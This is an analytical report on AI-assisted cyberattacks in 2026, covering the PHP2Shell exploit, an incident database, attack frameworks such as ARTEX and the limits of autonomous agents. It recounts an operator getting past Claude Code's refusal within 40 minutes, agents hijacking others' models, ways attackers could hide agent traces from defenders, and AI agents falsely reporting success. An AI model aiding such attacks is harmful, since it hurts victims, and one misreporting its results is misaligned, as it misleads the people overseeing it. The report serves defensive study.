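Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, speaking to SC Media UK, distinguished between many attempts, a working exploit on one server and mass exploitation across many configurations. People raising the early alarm often confused them. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that the American agency CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, five days after saying it had not seen exploitation. An entry in that catalogue means that someone has used a flaw, but doesn't show how many victims there are.

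### From a working exploit to mass harm

The main obstacle was that web servers differ. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer who says he does not specialise in exploits, examined the best public exploit he could find. He found that it depended on the exact build of PHP and the operating system, and that a busy site's normal traffic would interfere with it. An attacker who didn't know a site's configuration might need 50,000 attempts to cover the likely combinations. At his optimistic estimate of ten seconds each, these would take nearly six days for one site, and other traffic would force the attacker to repeat many of them. The owner would probably notice, and many sites already have filters that block such attempts.

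A benchmark hides most of this difficulty, because the exploit only has to work on the version of the program that the tester picked.

Defenders also had a head start, because the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to install the fix before the public announcement. Whittaker attributes the lack of mass break-ins to this and to the difficulty of the flaws. If Brindle's online shop is with one of those hosts, it may have been safe before its contractor heard of the problem.

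The best exploits stayed private. The security companies Calif and Trail of Bits did not publish theirs. Trail of Bits' chief executive said its exploit worked on servers with standard settings and protections. Around 26 October, the security analyst Sanabria thought that none of the public exploits worked. He warned that public exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have.

He was right to be cautious. Within days, the Israeli security company Dream described a suspected Chinese attacker who had developed a private exploit for one vendor's firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network. The attacker first tested it in a laboratory. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attacker then narrowed down the targets:

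| Stage of selection | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found with a search engine for internet-connected devices | About 19,000 |
| Answered with their software version | About 5,000 |
| In the four chosen countries, with a version the exploit fitted | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 or 25 |

The lower count is from *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). By either count, the attacker got into about 10 per cent of the final list, close to the estimate for Cairn's shops. The similar rates do not mean that the two attacks were equally good, since the attacker had chosen these 240 because the exploit should work on them, whereas the shops had no known weakness.

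Firewalls running the same software are much more alike than websites are, so one carefully built exploit can work on many of them. An ordinary script can then attack them one by one without an AI agent making any decisions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that attackers had still not compromised any WordPress site. PaperCut is also a single product, which may partly explain why attackers could hit hundreds of its users so quickly.

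Dream's evidence that AI helped is reasonable but indirect. The attacker had installed Claude Code and set up a hacking tool to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that a model had worked on them. None of this shows how much of the exploit AI wrote. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a webshell for later. The other two seemed to belong to an American government-affiliated organisation, and the attacker followed up on those with a custom attack. A person apparently had to recognise which victims were worth more effort.

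In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The predictions were too dramatic. Luitjes complained about AI security vendors who had told people to patch within 15 minutes, and some precautions were disruptive, with Japanese banks going offline. But the lack of mass break-ins does not show that the warnings were unnecessary, because they led people to patch and block the attacks. Arghire reported that over 22.6 million internet-facing systems were potentially affected. Luitjes thought the most likely victims were quiet sites with near-default settings and no protection against bots, which could easily include a small tile wholesaler's shop.

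### How quickly attacks follow a patch

Mythos Preview produced its first exploit for a patched Windows flaw in 31 minutes in Anthropic's test. The real cases have several different delays, depending on what one counts:

| Event | Time relative to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploit the PaperCut flaws | Before it |
| Researchers have working PaperCut exploits | Within 1 day |
| GreyNoise tracks the large PaperCut campaign | 4 days after |
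| First attempts to exploit PHP2Shell | 4 days before |
| Most of the firewall break-ins with PHP2Shell | 2 to 3 days after |

The time to a first exploit has become very short for some flaws, and a patch doesn't protect against attackers who started before it came out. The time to widespread harm depends much more on how similar the targets are and how many have installed the fix. A benchmark can measure only the time to a first exploit. A flaw in a product that is nearly identical everywhere may be more urgent to patch than a more famous flaw that needs a different exploit on every server.

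### More zero-days in use

Google saw attackers use 22 zero-days in August, twice the average of 11 a month from earlier in 2026. Zero-days do not appear independently, because an attack that combines two flaws, as the PaperCut attack did, adds two to the count. If they did appear independently at the earlier rate, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 440 months, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Linked zero-days make such a month more likely to occur by chance.

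AI could have raised the zero-day count by helping attackers find flaws. It could also have raised it by helping defenders, who may find a flaw and then learn from old logs that someone was already using it. The count would then rise without any more attacks. It would also rise if attackers became easier to detect, because a larger share of their zero-days would be discovered. exploit_agent does not explain the increase, since it works from patches.

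Google's May report linked one zero-day to AI by examining the exploit's code. Examining the code of all 22 from August, and of a sample from 2025, would give a better idea of AI's contribution than the monthly totals. This method would still miss any exploit whose author had deleted the comments that pointed to AI.

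## The public record of AI-assisted attacks

Cases such as the Cairn campaign and exploit_agent show what some attackers have done, but not how common such attacks are. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, announced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a database that collects and counts these cases. It listed 289 incidents between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, and shows a sharp rise in attacks where AI did some of the hacking itself. The rise is probably real, but the database is a poor guide to the total number of attacks.

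### What counts as an incident

Each entry is one operation for which an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has publicly stated that the attackers used AI, or given credible reason to suspect it. Failed attacks are included, such as several attempts in 2024 to fool employees with a cloned voice.

Every entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Incidents |
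|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so, with evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

An incident can be labeled "confirmed" without an outsider having checked it. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through another incident database, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents lack a second independent publisher. They may still be true, since often only one company can see what happened. Extra coverage may also add little. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, has 34 reports on GTG-1002's espionage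 campaign, but journalists had to rely on Anthropic for what Claude did.

The database also sorts incidents by how much of the attack AI ran. AI assisted a person in 197 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. These categories roughly match the three levels of autonomy described at the start. The database counts the 92 semi-autonomous and independent attacks together as those in which AI "did attack work":

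| Year | Incidents | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share with attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16 per cent |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45 per cent |

The grades apply to whether the attackers used AI, which is usually easier to establish than how much the AI did. Accounts of exploit_agent differed on whether a person took part, so an incident's category can depend on which account an editor trusts.

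### Deepfakes in the early years

Judging by their titles, all five incidents from 2023 and 10 of the 27 from 2024 are frauds that used *deepfakes* or cloned voices to imitate real people. One is the fake video call to the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Such a call deceives an employee, but the AI does not break into anything. Two more incidents from 2024 involve "LLMjacking", the theft of paid access to AI models, so AI is at least part of what was stolen.

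Without the deepfakes, the database would have no incidents for 2023 and 17 for 2024. So the total of 289 overstates how much AI hacking the public knows about, and the growth since 2024 may be steeper than the totals show. Deepfakes still made up five of the nine entries for January 2025.

The number of attacks in which AI did attack work is more useful than the percentage. All the deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 are in the category where AI assisted a person, so the percentage would rise if editors stopped adding deepfakes.

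Counting operations also hides their size. A single fraudulent phone call counts as one incident, and so would an attack on 1,200 websites.

### Four recent reports

These reports appeared between late October and early December. All but the Japanese one came out after the 17 November count.

In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed five attacks by AI agents, the first in the country. Its director said that four had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption.

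In *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026) described a break-in, linked to the penetration-testing framework CyberStrikeAI, at an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and had webshells on three more servers within 13 minutes. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, adds that Microsoft described seven other attacks that probably used AI, on targets including governments, retailers and railways.

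In October, an attacker used CyberStrikeAI to divide work among 44 AI agents and test for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) does not say how many the attacker got into. The security company TrendAI found this case on a server the attacker had left exposed, along with two other cases in which people did most of the work.

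Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins across several platforms. The agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces.

The internet provider's case would be hard to categorise. The hacked machines were in contact with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel, which is good evidence that the attacker had the tool. But Microsoft said this did not show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The attack's speed doesn't show this either, because an operator could have spent days studying the provider beforehand. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) notes that Microsoft's timings leave out any preparation before the first event it observed.

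### Attacks that never reach the record

Most of the biases make the count too low. First, researchers find careless attackers more easily than careful ones. The Cairn panels, exploit_agent and TrendAI's three cases were all discovered because somebody left a server open. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven servers that were also left open, which belonged to people linked to two ransomware groups.

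This bias probably also makes AI look more autonomous than it usually is. An agent that tries thousands of things faster than a person could is fairly easy to recognise, but an attacker who asks a chatbot to repair a script leaves little sign of the chatbot's help on the victim's network.

AI companies have the clearest evidence, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. But each company sees only its own models, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can split an attack among several providers so that none of them sees the whole attack. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only a subset of its bans. The database has 80 incidents from all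 sources for the whole of 2025. One operation can use many accounts, as GTG-1002's did, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Still, most of the misuse Anthropic detects probably never becomes a public incident of its own.

A model that attackers run on their own machines leaves no log with any provider. According to Decipher, the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX, another attack framework, mostly ran it with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. If they use DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek may have records, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't. If they run the model themselves, investigators have only the traces at the victim and any they find on the attacker's server. The database names a model in 119 of its 289 incidents. This gap in the record could grow as open-weight models improve, so a future fall in reported attacks might only mean that attackers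 had switched models.

Victims have little reason to come forward. *How Durable is Our Visibility* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 per cent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, and reporting a crime to the police does not make it public. One exception is Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. It disclosed that an attack using "agentic techniques" had exposed customers' names and email addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Confirms Intrusion Into Internal Tools and Exposure of Customer Identity Data* (2026).

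The Swiss cases show that voluntary reports can mislead about how often attacks succeed. Four of the five reported attacks succeeded, compared with one in twelve in the Cairn campaign, but a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The Swiss NCSC said in its first announcement, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later the figure was four of five, and nobody explained the change. If Swiss organisations had blocked fifty other attacks without noticing that an agent was behind them, the true success rate would be about 7 per cent.

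### What pushes the count up

Security firms gain from alarming reports because they sell protection. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, lists 15 of its products and services above Dekel and Fakterman's article. But Unit 42 withdrew its claim about PHP2Shell, and commercial interest is more likely to affect how a firm describes an attack than to lead it to invent one. For example, a firm may call an operation autonomous when a person was checking on it every hour. That would leave the total at 289 but put the incident in a more frightening category.

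An incident can be among the 110 with "strong" evidence even if AI made no difference to the attack. It can qualify because the criminals' code looks as though a model wrote it, which is hardly surprising now that many programmers use AI to write code. Including such incidents makes the total overstate what AI has changed.

Some recent warnings come from agencies with no product to sell. Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, and Italy's national response team described cases it had observed in which agents broke into many systems within hours. These agencies have an interest in getting companies to improve their security, but their accounts give the claim of a recent increase some support from outside the industry.

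The public record almost certainly undercounts attacks that involved AI. It could easily overstate the share of them in which AI carried out attack work, because autonomous attacks are easier to recognise and more newsworthy.

### Is the rise real?

The database can undercount real attacks in which AI did attack work and still show their growth accurately, as long as it includes about the same share of them each year, however small. The number it lists rose from 13 in 2025 to 79 in 2026, roughly sixfold, with six weeks of 2026 still to come. Real attacks also rose about sixfold if the share stayed the same, but only about doubled if the share tripled because more researchers were looking.

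Better detection could explain the entire rise only if *p* were six times as high as in 2025. A rough check is the number of incidents in which AI only assisted a person, which rose by less than half over the same period, from 67 to 98. If researchers had become much better at noticing and publishing any use of AI, these incidents should have risen a lot too.

The check isn't perfect, because the threshold for publishing may have changed. A state hacker asking ChatGPT for help was news in February 2024, and the database lists five such incidents for that month. By late 2026 a security firm might not report that, and might search specifically for autonomous agents instead. This could hold down the number of reports about hackers asking chatbots for help and raise the number about autonomous agents. But the free frameworks that attackers now use were much less widespread in 2025, so a large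 increase once they became available is plausible. I think most of the rise is real, though "sixfold" is far too precise.

### Counting attack consoles

Researchers can also look for attackers' tools directly. One such tool, ARTEX, automates several stages of an attack, from finding targets to stealing data. *FBI Says ARTEX AI Tool Helped Hackers Gain Privileged Access* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in November that ARTEX had helped hackers gain privileged access in under three hours. Its users control it through a web console with a recognisable icon, so anyone who scans the internet can count the publicly visible consoles.

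ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but copies had already spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) lists 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, nearly all first seen after the removal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, but 900 to 1,300 appeared each week after 8 October.

The console count is strong evidence that many people installed ARTEX within a few weeks, but weak evidence about attacks. Many consoles belong to researchers and to security teams testing their own companies. The count also treats each internet address as a separate console, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and someone who moved ARTEX that often from 8 October to 24 November would have added about six consoles to the count.

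The roughly 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a better guide to the scale, because consoles that change servers inflate a weekly count much less. That figure may still overstate the number of operations, since one operation can run several consoles at once, as the one behind the 14 Cairn panels apparently did. It also leaves out consoles that their owners have hidden from scans.

Counts of a single tool can also change because attackers switch tools. CyberStrikeAI's owner discontinued it in November after criminals had abused it. By then, the attacker in Microsoft's case had replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX on the same server infrastructure. A count of ARTEX consoles would show a new user, although the attacker had been using AI all along. The Swiss agency's figure covers more than one tool. It shows that the number of such agents reachable online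 had almost doubled since October, but it doesn't count attacks.

Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source attack frameworks, of which only 14 have turned up in real attacks and 7 have links to confirmed breaches. The biases in the incident database affect these figures too, so criminals may have used some of the other 140 without anyone noticing. The share of ARTEX consoles that attackers control is unknown. If it were 1 per cent, the final week's count would include about 42 attackers' consoles, and at 10 per cent about 420. Researchers could estimate the share by tracing who runs a random sample of consoles. The console counts show that the adoption gap for a free tool can shrink to weeks, but not how many of the new users have attacked anyone.

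## What limited the agents and where people were needed

Agents got furthest where nobody was defending the target and where breaking in was the whole task. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Target | Defender | Degree of autonomy | Result | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Simulated company networks | None | AI ran the attack once inside | Astra models finished Zero Energy in every completed run | Building the scaffold, giving access |
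| Mythos Preview | Copies of real software | None | AI searched and wrote exploits alone | Many working exploits, none for Linux remotely | Choosing programs, checking findings |
| RAND's studies | Prepared challenges | None | First a chatbot, later an agent | Little clear uplift from the chatbot; the agent solved everything | Restarting stuck processes |
| Live networks | A university; real companies by accident | Staff who held back; ordinary defences | AI worked alone | Second place among testers; several companies breached | Setting up and watching the tests |
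| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | Ordinary defences | AI ran stages between human decisions | A handful of break-ins | Framework, targets, approvals, checking |
| Cairn campaign | 1,200 websites | Ordinary defences | Little supervision, exact amount unclear | About 100 companies breached | Choosing targets, using the access |
| exploit_agent | Popular web applications | Ordinary defences | No person between patch and attack | Some victims, number unknown | Framework, choice of applications, perhaps later stages |
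| Public record | 289 incidents | Varied | AI ran alone in 25 | No usable success rate | Some part in the other 264 |

No row combines a defender who was watching, an agent working alone and an attacker who is known to have profited.

### Active defence

Defenders have stopped some agents and missed others. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender kept the attacker out of a military network but only slowed it down in a company's. Hugging Face had a security team, but the agents still spent a weekend inside its systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent trying to get credentials for its Amazon cloud services, but that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. These three cases don't give a reliable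 failure rate for the attacker, because other companies may have blocked it without saying so.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested several models against a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, each model issued commands one at a time, without its usual scaffold. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrator control. This is fairly good evidence that a better model can get past some defences without a better scaffold. However, Booz Allen scored the models using sensors that record an attack but don't stop it, so the test is less informative about networks where somebody acts on the alerts.

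Researchers have more evidence that agents leave traces than that defenders notice those traces in time. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents in simulated attacks, found that the agents repeatedly did things that standard security software already looks for, such as trying to read stored passwords. The study did not measure how often this would raise a confident alert, and left that to later work.

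*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Unit 42's study of more than ten real campaigns between July and September. In one, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. When a person was at the keyboard, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. The agents also left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts.

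These signs help an investigator afterwards, but attackers could easily remove them. They could slow the agent to the human pace, so that those 800 commands would take a little over five hours instead of 140 minutes, and they could delete the notes with a simple program.

Many attackers may not try to avoid detection, because they can also succeed by finishing before anyone reacts. John Hultquist of Google told ITPro that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to". *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports another Unit 42 case, in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours. An attack that short could start after staff go home in the evening and finish before they return the next morning.

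Better models and better scaffolds can therefore help an attacker against defenders, but more attempts on the same network can hurt the attacker, since each one may raise an alarm.

### Unfamiliar and cluttered systems

Agents still struggle with large networks. Before adding any defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their attacking agent on two commercial practice labs. It captured all five flags in one lab within 77 minutes, but only 52 per cent of the flags in the other, a network of 15 machines. On eight MHBench networks it captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on the small and medium-sized networks. The MHBench sessions ended after an hour, so the agent may have missed flags on the larger networks only because it ran out of time.

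The decoys in *AgentCyberRange* and the graphical interfaces on the university network caused similar difficulties. But this constraint is weakening quickly. The Astra models found their way through Zero Energy without a planted route, and OpenAI's agents did the same inside Hugging Face.

More computing also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose *log-linearly* with computing, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens took an agent four steps further, it would need 100 million to go another four. A better model can get further with the same token limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6.

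An attacker who does not need a particular victim can also move on to another, as in the Cairn campaign, or pick nearly identical targets, like the firewalls attacked with PHP2Shell. Unfamiliar systems mostly protect a company that an attacker specifically wants to target.

### Errors over long chains

An agent can be good at every step of an attack and still rarely finish it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At a success rate of 95 per cent per step, an agent would have a 19 per cent chance of finishing a 32-step attack like the one in The Last Ones. At 98 per cent per step, it would have a 52 per cent chance.

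Retries help even more. If an agent can retry each step once without penalty, a step fails only when both attempts fail. At a 95 per cent success rate per attempt, that happens 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 92 per cent.

Retries are free on a range because nobody reads the logs. On a defended network, a wrong password or a crashed program may lead someone to lock the account or disconnect the machine. Suppose a fraction *d* of failed first attempts ends the attack before the agent can retry. Each step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p*, which gives these results:

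| Success per attempt | Retries | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | None | 19 per cent |
| 98 per cent | None | 52 per cent |
| 95 per cent | One per step, always free | 92 per cent |
| 95 per cent | One per step, but a fifth of first failures end the attack | 68 per cent |
| 95 per cent | One per step, but half of first failures end the attack | 43 per cent |

A successful step can also give the attacker away. If each step carried a 2 per cent chance of being caught, an agent that never made a mistake would have only a 52 per cent chance of finishing a 32-step attack.

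Real steps are not independent, though. An agent that does not know how to do something will probably fail at it again, so a retry helps much less than the table suggests. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Errors also carry over, because a password the agent records wrongly in one step will fail in the next. *Autonomous Adversary* found agents unreliable at handling credentials, which often connect one step to another. But success carries over too, as at Hugging Face, where one account with too many rights gave the agents access to several clusters at once.

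The simple model, which treats all steps as equally difficult and independent, fits the results of The Last Ones poorly. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its first 10 runs, which under this model implies a 96.3 per cent success rate on each of the 32 steps. Its failed runs should then have completed about 12 steps on average, but they completed about 18. Seven failed runs is a small sample, but this difference would be expected if a few difficult steps late in the attack caused most of the failures.

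A better model helps more with such steps than another attempt does. A scaffold that keeps notes and checks results helps with careless mistakes and lost information. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy suggest that long chains of steps no longer hinder the best models much when nobody is defending the network.

### False reports of success

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims, and ARTEMIS reported a failed login as successful. An unskilled attacker may not notice these mistakes. CSIS describes two types of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws because both used templates generated by WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. Such flaws can sometimes let victims recover their files without paying.

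More attempts make this problem worse. Scaffolds that test claims automatically have reduced it the most, though mainly for claims about access rather than claims about the value of stolen documents.

### Access to strong models

As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no hacking operations that used its Mythos-class models, so restrictions on access seem to have had some effect. The restrictions did not stop attacks with weaker models, such as the cheap DeepSeek model that the Cairn operator apparently used. AISI found in July that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

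Safeguards also sometimes delay a determined attacker only briefly. In 2025 and 2026, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. According to CSIS, Claude Code at first refused to do reconnaissance, but 40 minutes later the operator had got around its safeguards and was carrying out the attack. The operator was capable, and a novice might have taken much longer or given up.

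Other attackers steal access to models. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that its makers designed to run a full attack without a person, using other people's models. The design does not show that the agent works, but hijacking would make somebody else pay for the tokens, and the model provider's records would point to the wrong customer.

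A good scaffold can make up for part of the difference between models. According to The Next Web's headline on the Booz Allen test, a cheap piece of software erased the models' ranking. If that result holds more widely, keeping the best model from attackers will achieve less than a ranking of models without scaffolds implies.

### Industrial equipment

There is much less evidence on industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview overcame the obstacle on Cooling Tower within weeks, at least in a simulation without defenders.

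None of the eight cases shows an agent taking control of real machinery. Two of the successful Swiss attacks hit operators of critical infrastructure without causing major disruption, but getting into an operator's network does not necessarily give an attacker control of its equipment. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage may also have no private copy of the plant to practise on, so a failed attempt at the real plant could reveal the plan or put the equipment into an unexpected state.

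Even states with many skilled hackers have struggled with attacks of this kind. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy systems at the start of the 2022 invasion. The attacks were small, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Cheaper hacking would have let Russia attempt more of them, but would not by itself have made the damage last.

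### Turning access into money or intelligence

Break-ins have become easier, but attackers haven't shown that they can use all the access they gain. Nobody has shown that either the Cairn operator or the novice who broke into 14 companies made money. More break-ins may only add to the backlog of companies that a person has to examine. If a person needed half a day for each of the 100 companies that Cairn's agents breached, examining them all would take ten weeks, while the attacks took about three.

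AI can help with this stage too. GTG-2002 used Claude to study victims' finances and write ransom notes. Attackers can also make the victim's own systems send the money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, about AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger payments. These attackers don't need to find a buyer for stolen data or negotiate a ransom, but they still need an account to receive the money and a way to withdraw it before the bank reverses the payment. The term "AI-assisted" also doesn't specify how much of the work a person did.

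CSIS describes how North Korean operatives use AI to create false identities, pass video interviews and do the work of three or four remote jobs at once. Their salaries give them income that does not depend on selling anything they steal.

Spies need to understand the material they steal. A better model can help by sorting and translating documents, but a person still has to decide what a government should do with them. Criminals would still need to find a launderer they can trust, even if a better scaffold could connect an agent to payment services or an analyst's database.

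### Why people were involved

Some human work was needed because the AI fell short. For example, people restarted stuck processes and caught findings the AI had made up. Better models and scaffolds are reducing this work. The Cairn operator ran too many attacks at once to step in often and fix each one.

Attackers may also involve a person to limit their own risk. A spy agency that breaks into the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic crisis, and a criminal who locks a hospital's files may attract far more police attention than one who locks Brindle's. An approval step makes sense for such attackers even if the agent is usually right. They may keep it long after it stops being technically necessary. An attacker with less to lose can drop it today, and exploit_agent attacked without asking anyone.

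Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a person's approval was necessary or a precaution. Booz Allen (2026) writes that people now intervene "only at critical decision points", which could mean either. Running GTG-1002's framework on a cyber range with every request approved automatically would help show which it was. If the agents did just as well, the approvals were mainly a precaution.

Much of the remaining work, from setting up the framework to laundering the money, is outside the intrusion. Someone would still have to do this work even if a model could hack perfectly, although other software might do some of it, as it apparently did when the Cairn operator chose targets.

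People may also do a step themselves because it is easy. According to Faisal, the attackers in the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied first planted webshells through vulnerable web applications and only then handed over to an agent. This is almost the reverse of the Cairn campaign, where agents broke in and often stopped there. The attackers who planted the webshells may have doubted that an agent could get in, but they may equally have had a script that did it with no extra effort.

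### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors without help. People therefore provided the strategy, divided operations into manageable tasks, and stepped in when something went wrong. The report also said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end attack in the real world.

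This was a fair summary of the evidence from 2025, but much of it went out of date within the year. The best models can now sustain a long attack, as the complete runs of The Last Ones and the intrusion into Hugging Face showed, though they still try many things that do not work.

Google has since reported a real-world end-to-end attack by exploit_agent, so the statement about real-world attacks is out of date if "end-to-end" is defined narrowly. There is still no well-documented case that includes choosing the victim and profiting from the attack.

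Other parts of the report's judgement have held up better. People still played some part in most of the incidents in Miessler's database. The report also found that progress was uneven, with one system placing in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solving nothing in a professional one. The same pattern continues at a much higher level, where GPT-6 Astra solved some of Irregular's hard challenges but none of the elite ones.

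### Are organisational limits giving way?

In its spring 2026 commentary, CSIS argued that people were still central to directing attacks and checking AI's output. It cited an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups would gain the most. These groups know enough to spot AI's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations. Hughes and colleagues stress organisation more. They found that dull work such as cashing out holds many criminal businesses back. If so, better hacking tools will not help those businesses much.

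Bahrami and colleagues, who write about states at war rather than criminals, argue that the limits are disappearing. They describe a "human ceiling" on what hackers have achieved over three decades. A team can find only so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many campaigns at once, and it needs time to replace a tool that the enemy has discovered. AI could remove these limits because it can do more work without more people. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds hacking agents, so she has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

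They are right about the number of attacks. GTG-1002 and the Cairn operator both ran more intrusions at once than the same number of people could have managed by hand. But they also describe limits that have little to do with staff. A military attack has to work at the right moment, and commanders need to know how much damage it did. They also cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that improving speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two. exploit_agent fits this so far, because it is fast but leaves conspicuous traces.

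CSIS's position last spring now looks too cautious about criminals' break-ins, but Hughes and colleagues' point about the rest of the criminal business still has a lot of support. If the limits on the rest of the business were also weakening, victims' losses should rise along with the number of break-ins. The payments in India are an early sign that this may be starting, but CERT-In's warning does not show that AI removed the need for people to collect the money.

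## How to estimate the distance from a test to practice

A test score alone does not show how often the same agent would succeed against real companies. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between tests and real attacks by estimating the cost of each stage of an attack, studying what attackers choose to use, and building harder tests. None of these methods gives a reliable success rate, but they suggest what to ask about a new claim.

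### Which stages AI could make cheaper

Google DeepMind's method treats the danger as a fall in the price of attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, compare it to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the cost of a basket of goods, and DeepMind wanted to track the cost of a basket of attacks as models improve. The method has four steps:

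1. Choose typical attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They settled on seven attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two common attacks on websites.
2. Find the *bottlenecks*, the stages that cost an attacker the most.
3. Test a model on tasks from those stages.
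4. Estimate how much cheaper the model would make each attack.

The 12,000 attempts include cases where hackers asked a model to research a published flaw or make a fraudulent email more persuasive, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

Ten security experts at Google studied thirteen major attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, to find the bottlenecks. They estimated the work and money that a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Any stage that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the exploit or malware made up the largest share, 36 per cent on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19 per cent.

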